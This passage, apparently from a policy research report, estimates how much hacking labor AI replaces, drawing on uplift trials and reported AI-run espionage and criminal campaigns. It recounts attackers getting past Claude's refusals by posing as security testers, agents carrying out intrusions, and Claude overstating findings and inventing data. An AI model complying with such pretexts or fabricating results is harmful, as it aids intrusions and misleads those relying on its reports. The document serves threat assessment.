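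Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws. If that cut a flaw's average life from 6.9 years to one, an agency that found seven flaws a year would keep a stock of only seven. It would lose most of its advantage over the newcomer, and both would have to keep finding flaws at a high rate. Even without AI, the average life varies with the software and the method of counting. Another RAND study, of publicly cataloged flaws, found an average of 1,115 days for those in companies' IT infrastructure, which would give the same agency a stock of about 21.

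These averages need caution because public research on zero-days is sparse, as *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* (Herr, Ablon and colleagues, 2017) points out. The data also predate today's models and update cycles. At the Dartmouth meeting, a participant with more than 25 years of experience said that one Apple update can force exploit developers to revise all their products. Participants thought AI might make exploits cheaper but had seen no major public advance by October 2025. Since then, GPT-6 Astra has succeeded on every attempt at Irregular's narrow tasks in finding and exploiting flaws, though this doesn't prove that it can produce the rarest and most expensive exploits.

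Many operations need no zero-days. Rob Joyce, then head of the US National Security Agency's hacking unit, said persistence and focus will get an attacker into any large network without them. Known flaws can remain useful for months. Smeets cites an average of 150 days for makers of industrial control systems to fix a flaw, and customers may take much longer to install the fix.

### Can an attacker simply buy the rest?

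Attackers can sometimes buy infrastructure, access and tools, depending on the resource and the target. In those cases, a budget already includes them, and AI that reduces the cost of labor leaves more money for them.

Infrastructure is the easiest to buy. A simple operation may need only one server to control the machines it infects. More ambitious operations cost more. Smeets reports that Fancy Bear, a Russian hacking group, spent over $95,000 on infrastructure to target people involved in the 2016 US presidential election. That is more than nine times OC2's whole budget but less than a tenth of OC3's.

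Rented infrastructure is also easier to lose. Technology companies close accounts they catch being used for illegal hacking, and in May 2025 Microsoft sued to take down 2,300 domains that criminals used to run information-stealing software. Attackers respond by replacing domains quickly, and DeSombre Bernsen and Bratus note that many state-linked groups go through malicious domains in far less than a week. Attackers therefore have to keep paying for infrastructure and setting it up again, though an AI agent could presumably reduce the setup labor.

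Money can also buy access to networks. One example is the hand-offs between criminal groups that Kutscher describes. DeSombre Bernsen and Bratus also report that private companies break into systems and pass the access to the US government. This matters for interpreting AI tests because an attacker who buys access starts from much the same position as an AI in AISI's corporate range, which begins with a foothold inside the network.

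Suppose access to a suitable company costs $5,000 (an invented price), and a failed intrusion alerts the company, so the attacker has to buy access to another. With the earlier $160 per attempt and a 60 percent success rate, each success costs ($5,000 + $160) / 0.6, or $8,600. Without the price of access, each success would cost $267. Buying access therefore moves the intrusion from OC1's budget to OC2's. It also makes up 97 percent of the cost, so free AI labor would hardly change the total.

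An attacker can buy access to a target only if someone is selling it. A ransomware group that will accept almost any victim can choose from whatever access is for sale, but a spy who wants one AI developer's weights may find no seller, or might have to pay far more. The typical market price for access is therefore a poor estimate of what it costs to reach a particular target.

AI can reduce the cost of writing tools, but attackers also have to test them before use. Smeets quotes the security expert Dan Geer, who considers it harder to know what a tool will encounter and how to handle it than to find an exploitable flaw. Testing is cheap if the target uses ordinary office software that anyone can install. It costs much more if the attacker has to guess how a custom system works or build a replica of an industrial plant.

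Some equipment is cheap too. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device. But someone has to get the cable to the right computer, and money helps with that only if the attacker can use it to persuade or deceive a person who has access.

### What needs years, a government or a human source

The table separates what money can buy quickly from what usually takes longer or needs something besides money. The classification is a judgment based on the evidence above.

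| Resource | What money can buy within weeks | What usually needs more |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Servers, domains and accounts | Detailed databases of targets, and systems that no outside provider can shut down |
| Network access | Access that someone already has for sale | Lasting access to one well-defended target |
| Tools | Code, including code that a model writes | Realistic tests against an unusual system |
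| Unknown flaws | A few exploits, if someone will sell them | A large stock, though AI may make this faster |
| Human sources | Help from an employee who accepts a bribe | An agent in a trusted position |
| State authority | Nothing directly | A government's permission and protection |

Access built over decades is hard to replace because it includes the results of earlier successful operations. RAND cites reports that US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011 and planned to place millions of implants, which are hidden devices or programs that give later access. An agency whose implant is already in the right network can skip the break-in. In the collection *New Thinking on UK Cyber Effects* (MacColl, De Angelis and colleagues, 2026), Soesanto and Gajos argue that effective military campaigns depend on building up access and positional advantage over time.

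Interception is another example. RAND rates eavesdropping and wiretaps at 2 for OC3, compared with 4 for OC4 and 5 for OC5. GCHQ hacked the Belgian telephone company Belgacom in stages between 2010 and 2011, until it could intercept the communications of people using smartphones abroad. An advanced AI might help a criminal group do the same. But an agency that can legally require a company in its own country to cooperate doesn't need to break in, and a criminal group can't get that authority by adding hacking labor.

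A state can lend its authority to others. In the same collection, Hüsch and Coventry argue that Britain's most plausible way to use private companies in offensive operations is a carefully limited warrant allowing them to do otherwise unlawful things for the state. A company with such a warrant could operate openly without facing prosecution at home, even if it had the same staff and AI models as a criminal group.

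But authority comes with restrictions, such as having government lawyers review targets and plans. Participants at the Dartmouth meeting agreed that the US government can't act quickly enough on its own to exploit many short-lived opportunities. A criminal group with an AI model could use an exposed password the same afternoon. State resources help most in long operations against difficult targets and may be a disadvantage when an opening lasts only a few hours.

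### Spending the savings on access

Money saved on labor can buy some of these resources. At $60 an hour, OC3's 9,600 hours of labor cost $576,000, leaving $424,000 of its $1 million budget. In the earlier example, a model does work equivalent to 9,600 expert hours for $128,000, including checking, which leaves $872,000. The extra $448,000 would pay for Fancy Bear's reported infrastructure more than four times over.

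The group could also use the money to bribe an employee, a route that RAND already rates at 4 for OC3. AI would then have helped the group get inside access without doing any of the persuading. A conversion that counts only the hours a model replaces would miss this effect. The group would still have to find a willing employee, and approaching the wrong person could alert the company.

An OC2 attacker has a much smaller budget of $10,000. At the same cost per expert hour, 240 hours from the model cost $3,200, leaving $6,800. That would cover a server and several $180 cables, but it's less than a tenth of what Fancy Bear spent on infrastructure and probably far too little to bribe a senior researcher at a leading AI company.

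## How much attacker labor has AI been shown to replace?

AI replaces labor only if people spend fewer hours on an attack than they would have spent without it:

hours saved = hours without AI − hours with AI

Suppose a professional needs 20 hours to carry out an intrusion alone, or three hours to direct and check a model that does it. The model saves 17 hours. If the professional could have finished in five hours with an ordinary automated scanner, the model saves only two. The task's expert-hour label might be 20 hours in both cases.

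Once a person has completed a task with AI, nobody can observe how many hours it would have taken them without it. Repeating the task wouldn't help, because the person would remember the solution. Researchers therefore compare groups of people working with and without AI. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) define human uplift studies as those that measure how access to AI affects human performance, through randomized controlled trials or similar methods. In a randomized trial, people are randomly assigned to work with or without AI, so the groups should be alike on average in everything else.

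### When the task was out of reach

Subtracting the time spent with AI from the time needed without it doesn't work if the person could never have finished the task alone. A novice who can't write an exploit after eight hours may not manage it after 800, so there may be no unaided time to subtract from. In that case, AI has given the novice a new ability, and an expert-hour label describes only how long the task would take an expert.

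An analyst could instead estimate the labor per success by dividing the length of a session by the success rate. If 2 percent of novices finish in an eight-hour session, one success takes 400 hours of novice labor on average. If 20 percent finish with AI, it takes 40. But if none of 39 novices finishes without AI, the true rate could be anything from zero to about 7 percent (the one-sided 95 percent limit), so one success would take at least 108 hours, with no upper limit. The method also assumes that every session has the same chance of success, whereas someone who lacks a necessary skill may fail every time.

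Comparing completion times only among people who finish causes a different error. Suppose ten strong hackers each need four hours without AI and two hours with it, while ten weaker hackers never finish without AI and each need seven hours with it. The average time among finishers is 4 hours without AI and 4.5 hours with it, so AI appears to slow people down although it helped all 20. Random assignment doesn't prevent this error, because AI changes who finishes.

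### RAND's trial with chatbots

The UK's AISI commissioned RAND to run a randomized trial of how much AI helps people below expert level with hacking. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 157 participants tested between September 2025 and January 2026. Half had access to AI. The participants included novices and more technical people, some with a background in cybersecurity.

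The AI group used chatbots built on leading models of the time, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants had up to eight hours to work on three attack chains, each a series of questions that led through a complete attack. The challenges covered network operations, exploiting operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws.

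Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. Novices who completed a challenge were 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants were 1.4 times faster. The speed differences were not statistically significant, and the effects on completing whole chains generally were not either.

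At these ratios, a novice would save 55 percent of their time and a technical participant 29 percent. A six-hour challenge would take the novice about 2.7 hours and the technical participant about 4.3. Because the ratios cover only people who finished, they have the selection problem described above, and the true savings could be larger or smaller.

A trial of this size can easily miss a real effect. Suppose 39 novices had AI and 39 did not, and the completion rate was 38 percent with AI and 20 percent without it. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference would run from about −2 to 38 percentage points. That range includes both no benefit and a very large one, so the trial doesn't establish that the chatbots were useless to novices.

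AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, because it gave participants some combination of basic skills and the motivation to continue. An expert might need only minutes for those questions, so a conversion into expert hours would give them little weight, even if they determine whether a novice gives up.

The chatbots' safety restrictions also reduced the benefit. Half of the AI group met refusals, and a fifth of the group needed three or more follow-up requests. An attacker using a model without these restrictions would lose less time.

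### The same challenges with an agent

RAND later tried Claude Code on the same challenges, using Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agent solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. Sperisen and colleagues gave it simple prompts that contained no meaningful hacking knowledge, and intervened only when a process stopped responding. They conclude that anyone able to install Claude Code could now solve these challenges without cybersecurity expertise.

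Besides using newer models, the later study replaced the chatbot with Claude Code and the participants with RAND's researchers. A chatbot user has to run the suggested commands, copy back the errors and keep going, while Claude Code can run the commands itself. To find out how much each change mattered, the researchers could test the newer models as chatbots and the older ones as agents, with new participants in both cases.

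The follow-up is good evidence that the agent could solve the challenges, because their answers can be checked. It is weaker evidence about novices, since it had no new participants and no control group. A real novice might fail to install the software, misread the result or not notice that a process had stopped. These obstacles seem small compared with writing an exploit, so RAND's conclusion is plausible for these challenges, but it remains an inference because the study didn't measure uplift.

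At best, the two studies together provide a lower bound on time saved. If someone works on a challenge for eight hours and fails, and an agent then solves it in one, the agent has saved more than seven hours. How much more is unknown, because the person might have succeeded in the ninth hour or never.

### A contest in which experts gained most

A larger comparison found the opposite pattern across skill levels. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) describes results from NeuroGrid, a three-day Hack The Box contest with 36 challenges. Of the teams that entered, 120 used AI agents and 958 did not. The AI teams completed up to 1.4 times as many challenges, and the best teams up to 4.1 times as many, but less skilled teams did worse with AI.

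If all the challenges had been equally hard, an elite team without AI would have needed about 12 days to match three days of work with it. But teams were not randomly assigned to use AI, so stronger or better-prepared teams may have been more likely to use agents, and would have solved more challenges anyway.

The difference from RAND's trial may also come from the tools. A chatbot can teach a novice the basics, while an agent may help most when its user can give it a good plan and recognize a wrong answer. But simple prompts were enough in RAND's follow-up, which makes this explanation less likely unless the contest's challenges were harder. Neither study supports applying a single speed-up to every attacker.

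### GTG-1002: an espionage campaign run largely by AI

Real operations show what attackers can do outside a test, but there is no matching campaign without AI to compare them with. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a group it calls GTG-1002 using Claude Code to attack roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group broke into a handful of them. Anthropic believes the group works for the Chinese state.

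Anthropic estimates that AI carried out 80 to 90 percent of the "tactical work", such as mapping networks, writing exploits, testing passwords and sorting stolen data. Anthropic inferred this share from the pace of the operation, the number of requests and the patterns of activity. Its shorter post under the same title attributes 80 to 90 percent of "the campaign" to AI, which is a broader claim because a campaign also includes choosing targets and preparing the attack system.

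The human operators chose the targets and persuaded Claude to cooperate by posing as employees of security firms doing defensive tests. They approved the move from reconnaissance to exploitation, the use of stolen passwords and the final choice of data to take. The shorter post puts this at perhaps four to six critical decisions per hacking campaign. Anthropic gives approximate times for two parts of the operation:

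| Part of the operation | Claude's time | Operator's time |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting a flaw | 1 to 4 hours | 2 to 10 minutes |
| Extracting and sorting a database | 2 to 6 hours | 5 to 20 minutes |

If the operator's shortest times go with Claude's shortest times, and the longest with the longest, the operator accounts for 3 to 5 percent of the combined time. That is less than the 10 to 20 percent of total effort that Anthropic attributes to people. The table also gives the time Claude ran, not the time an expert would have needed.

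Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented data, for example by claiming to have passwords that didn't work or by presenting public information as a discovery. This created more work for the human operators, who had to check its claims, and Anthropic considers it an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* reports an estimate from Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, that the work would otherwise have taken "a team of about 10 folks". RAND's OC3 team is also ten people, but Klein's estimate can't be converted into labor hours without a duration. The article doesn't explain how he arrived at it.

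Klein also said that the hardest part was building the attack system, which people did. The group worked mostly from 9 a.m. to 6 p.m. and took weekends off. These hours suggest that people stayed closely involved, since the group could have left Claude running overnight if it had needed almost no supervision. But the hours might just reflect when the staff launched new jobs.

### What outsiders doubted

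Some critics questioned whether AI had done anything that ordinary tools couldn't. CyberScoop quotes security researcher Kevin Beaumont, who objected that the techniques were off-the-shelf and that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the digital traces that let others recognize an attack. Klein replied that the company had shared them privately. Another researcher, Daniel Card, called the announcement a marketing stunt, according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*.

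The most important objection for measuring labor came from Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. She pointed out that outsiders didn't know which tasks AI had accelerated, which ones standard tools could have done, or how often people had to intervene. Anthropic found that the group relied overwhelmingly on open-source hacking tools. If Claude started a scanner that would have searched a thousand machines anyway, it saved only the labor of starting the scanner and reading the results.

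The number of successful intrusions is another reason for caution. SC Media took a "handful" of successes among 30 targets to mean a success rate of about 10 to 17 percent, which could reflect good defenses or the limits of the method. Work on the failed targets counts as saved labor only if a human team would have attacked them too. With less labor available, a human team might have chosen five targets and researched them better.

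These objections don't show that AI's contribution was small. Anthropic, unlike its critics, could see how the group used Claude, and the volume of activity makes it hard to believe that people typed each command. But the evidence for the 80 to 90 percent figure comes only from Anthropic, which sells the model and has an interest in showing that it can catch misuse.

### Why 90 percent of the work isn't 90 percent of the team

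A share of actions can be very different from a share of expert labor. In this invented example, AI performs 90 percent of the actions but only 23 percent of the work measured in expert hours:

| Who acts | Actions | Expert time per action | Expert hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 900 | 1 minute | 15 |
| People | 100 | 30 minutes | 50 |
| Total | 1,000 | – | 65 |

AI's share of the actions could also understate its share of the hours, for example if its actions include writing an exploit that would take an expert a week. The number of requests per second doesn't show how much labor AI replaced, because a simple program can send many requests without replacing much skilled work.

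Even a correct estimate of the share of hours AI takes over may leave out work that exists only because the attacker uses AI. Suppose a campaign would take people 1,000 hours and AI takes over 900 of them. People still do the other 100 hours of work, and they also spend 100 hours checking the AI's results and 300 hours building the attack system. The first campaign therefore takes them 500 hours, half the original total. If they reuse the system for ten campaigns, the average falls to 230 hours, still more than twice the 100 hours implied by the 90 percent share.

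The people an attacker still needs may also be the hardest to find. An attacker can't replace ten people with one if the remaining work needs a developer, an intelligence analyst and someone who can judge whether an exploit is safe to use, even if each is needed for only a few hours. Anthropic examined 832 accounts it had banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that orchestration, the ability to organize AI's work, now separates high-risk actors from low-risk ones, and technical skill no longer does.

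Orchestration may be getting easier too. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes attackers who used public frameworks such as PentAGI, which reproduce much of the system that GTG-1002 had to build. Those attackers would avoid most of the 300 hours in the example, but they would still have to check results and decide what to do with them.

Attackers might also keep the same staff and attack more targets. Klein described the human operator in GTG-1002 as able to "scale themselves fairly dramatically". If ten people used to attack three organizations and now attack 30 with AI, their output has increased tenfold with no reduction in staff.

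### Later operations with known staffing or duration

Anthropic's 2026 report covers hacking operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Several have a known headcount or duration, but the report does not give the hours people worked.

The clearest case of a very small staff is GTG-50029, a single French-speaking activist who attacked European political parties, media organizations and think tanks in spring 2026. The activist tracked 42 targets and broke into at least 14. The campaign used sub-agents for reconnaissance and code review, and included a previously undocumented way to create an administrator account on WordPress sites.

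The campaign ran for a month, or about 160 hours if the activist worked full time, which fits within OC2's labor. How much labor AI saved depends on how long the work would have taken without it. AI saved about 50 hours if each target would have taken five hours (210 in total), and about 680 if each would have taken 20 (840 in total). Without AI, the activist might also have chosen fewer targets or not run the campaign at all.

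The activist also used stolen API keys, the codes that give paid access to a model, so the keys' owners paid for the tokens. An attacker who does this pays almost no token fees, so the amount of AI work they can use is limited only by the supply of working keys and the risk of detection, not by their budget.

The reported headcount for GTG-10007 may be too low. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* describes the group as two Chinese undergraduates running an automated search for exploits, but Anthropic says only that two of the operators were undergraduates. One of the students had interned at a security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another, so the group is a poor example of what novices can do.

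GTG-10007 targeted roughly 50 organizations. One of its automated workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month, and some of its research continued while the operators were away. To estimate the labor saved, an analyst would need to know how many of those findings were real and how long the same people would have taken to find them without the automation. In its own lab, the group confirmed several previously unknown flaws in a major security product, but those came from a separate line of research.

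Reports on some criminal attacks give the duration but not the number of people involved. An affiliate of the ShinyHunters group extracted more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, belonging to over 40 organizations, in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all the work, according to Anthropic. In another intrusion, the attackers went from one stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Without a headcount and an estimate of how long the same people would have taken with their own scripts, these times don't show how much labor AI replaced.

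Between December 2025 and February 2026, an attacker targeted Mexican government organizations. The evidence on this campaign comes from outside the AI companies. The security firm Gambit recovered a large collection of the attacker's materials, and Dragos' *AI in the Breach* analyzes those concerning a municipal water utility. Dragos found that the attacker relied mainly on Claude to carry out the technical work and, after compromising the utility's office network, tried to reach the systems that control physical equipment.

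SC Media's *Hacker exploits AI tools to breach 9 Mexican government agencies* attributes the campaign to a single hacker and reports that Claude Code executed about 75 percent of the remote commands. This is again a share of actions, so it doesn't measure how long the hacker spent writing prompts, reading results and running the other quarter of the commands. Because the attacker is unidentified, the number of people involved is also less certain than it would be for a known group.

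Anthropic describes its cases as the most notable and novel it has found, not as typical misuse. People who spent weeks with a model and broke into nothing are less likely to appear among them, so averaging the published cases would overstate how much AI does for an ordinary attacker. Even in these cases, people generally still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them. In several of the most serious compromises, a person directed every step.

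### What a full labor account would require

No public source gives an audited account of the labor in a whole AI-assisted campaign. Such an account would include the hours people spent building tools, choosing targets, directing the model, checking its work and using what they stole. It would also need a credible estimate of how the same group would have pursued the same goal without AI, including which targets it would have dropped. An AI company's logs can cover only the activity on its own service.

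An authorized exercise could come closer if a company randomly assigned similar professional teams to attack copies of the same network with or without agents, and recorded every hour over several weeks. Lin and colleagues compared agents with professionals, which doesn't measure how many hours a professional saves by working with an agent. If a team without AI failed, the exercise would still give only a lower bound on the hours saved.

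The existing ratios apply to much narrower situations than OC3's six-month campaign by ten experienced professionals. Applying the 1.4-fold speed-up of RAND's technical participants to OC3's 9,600 hours would imply a saving of about 2,700 hours. But that speed-up was not statistically significant, and it came from people below expert level who finished a challenge with 2025 chatbots.
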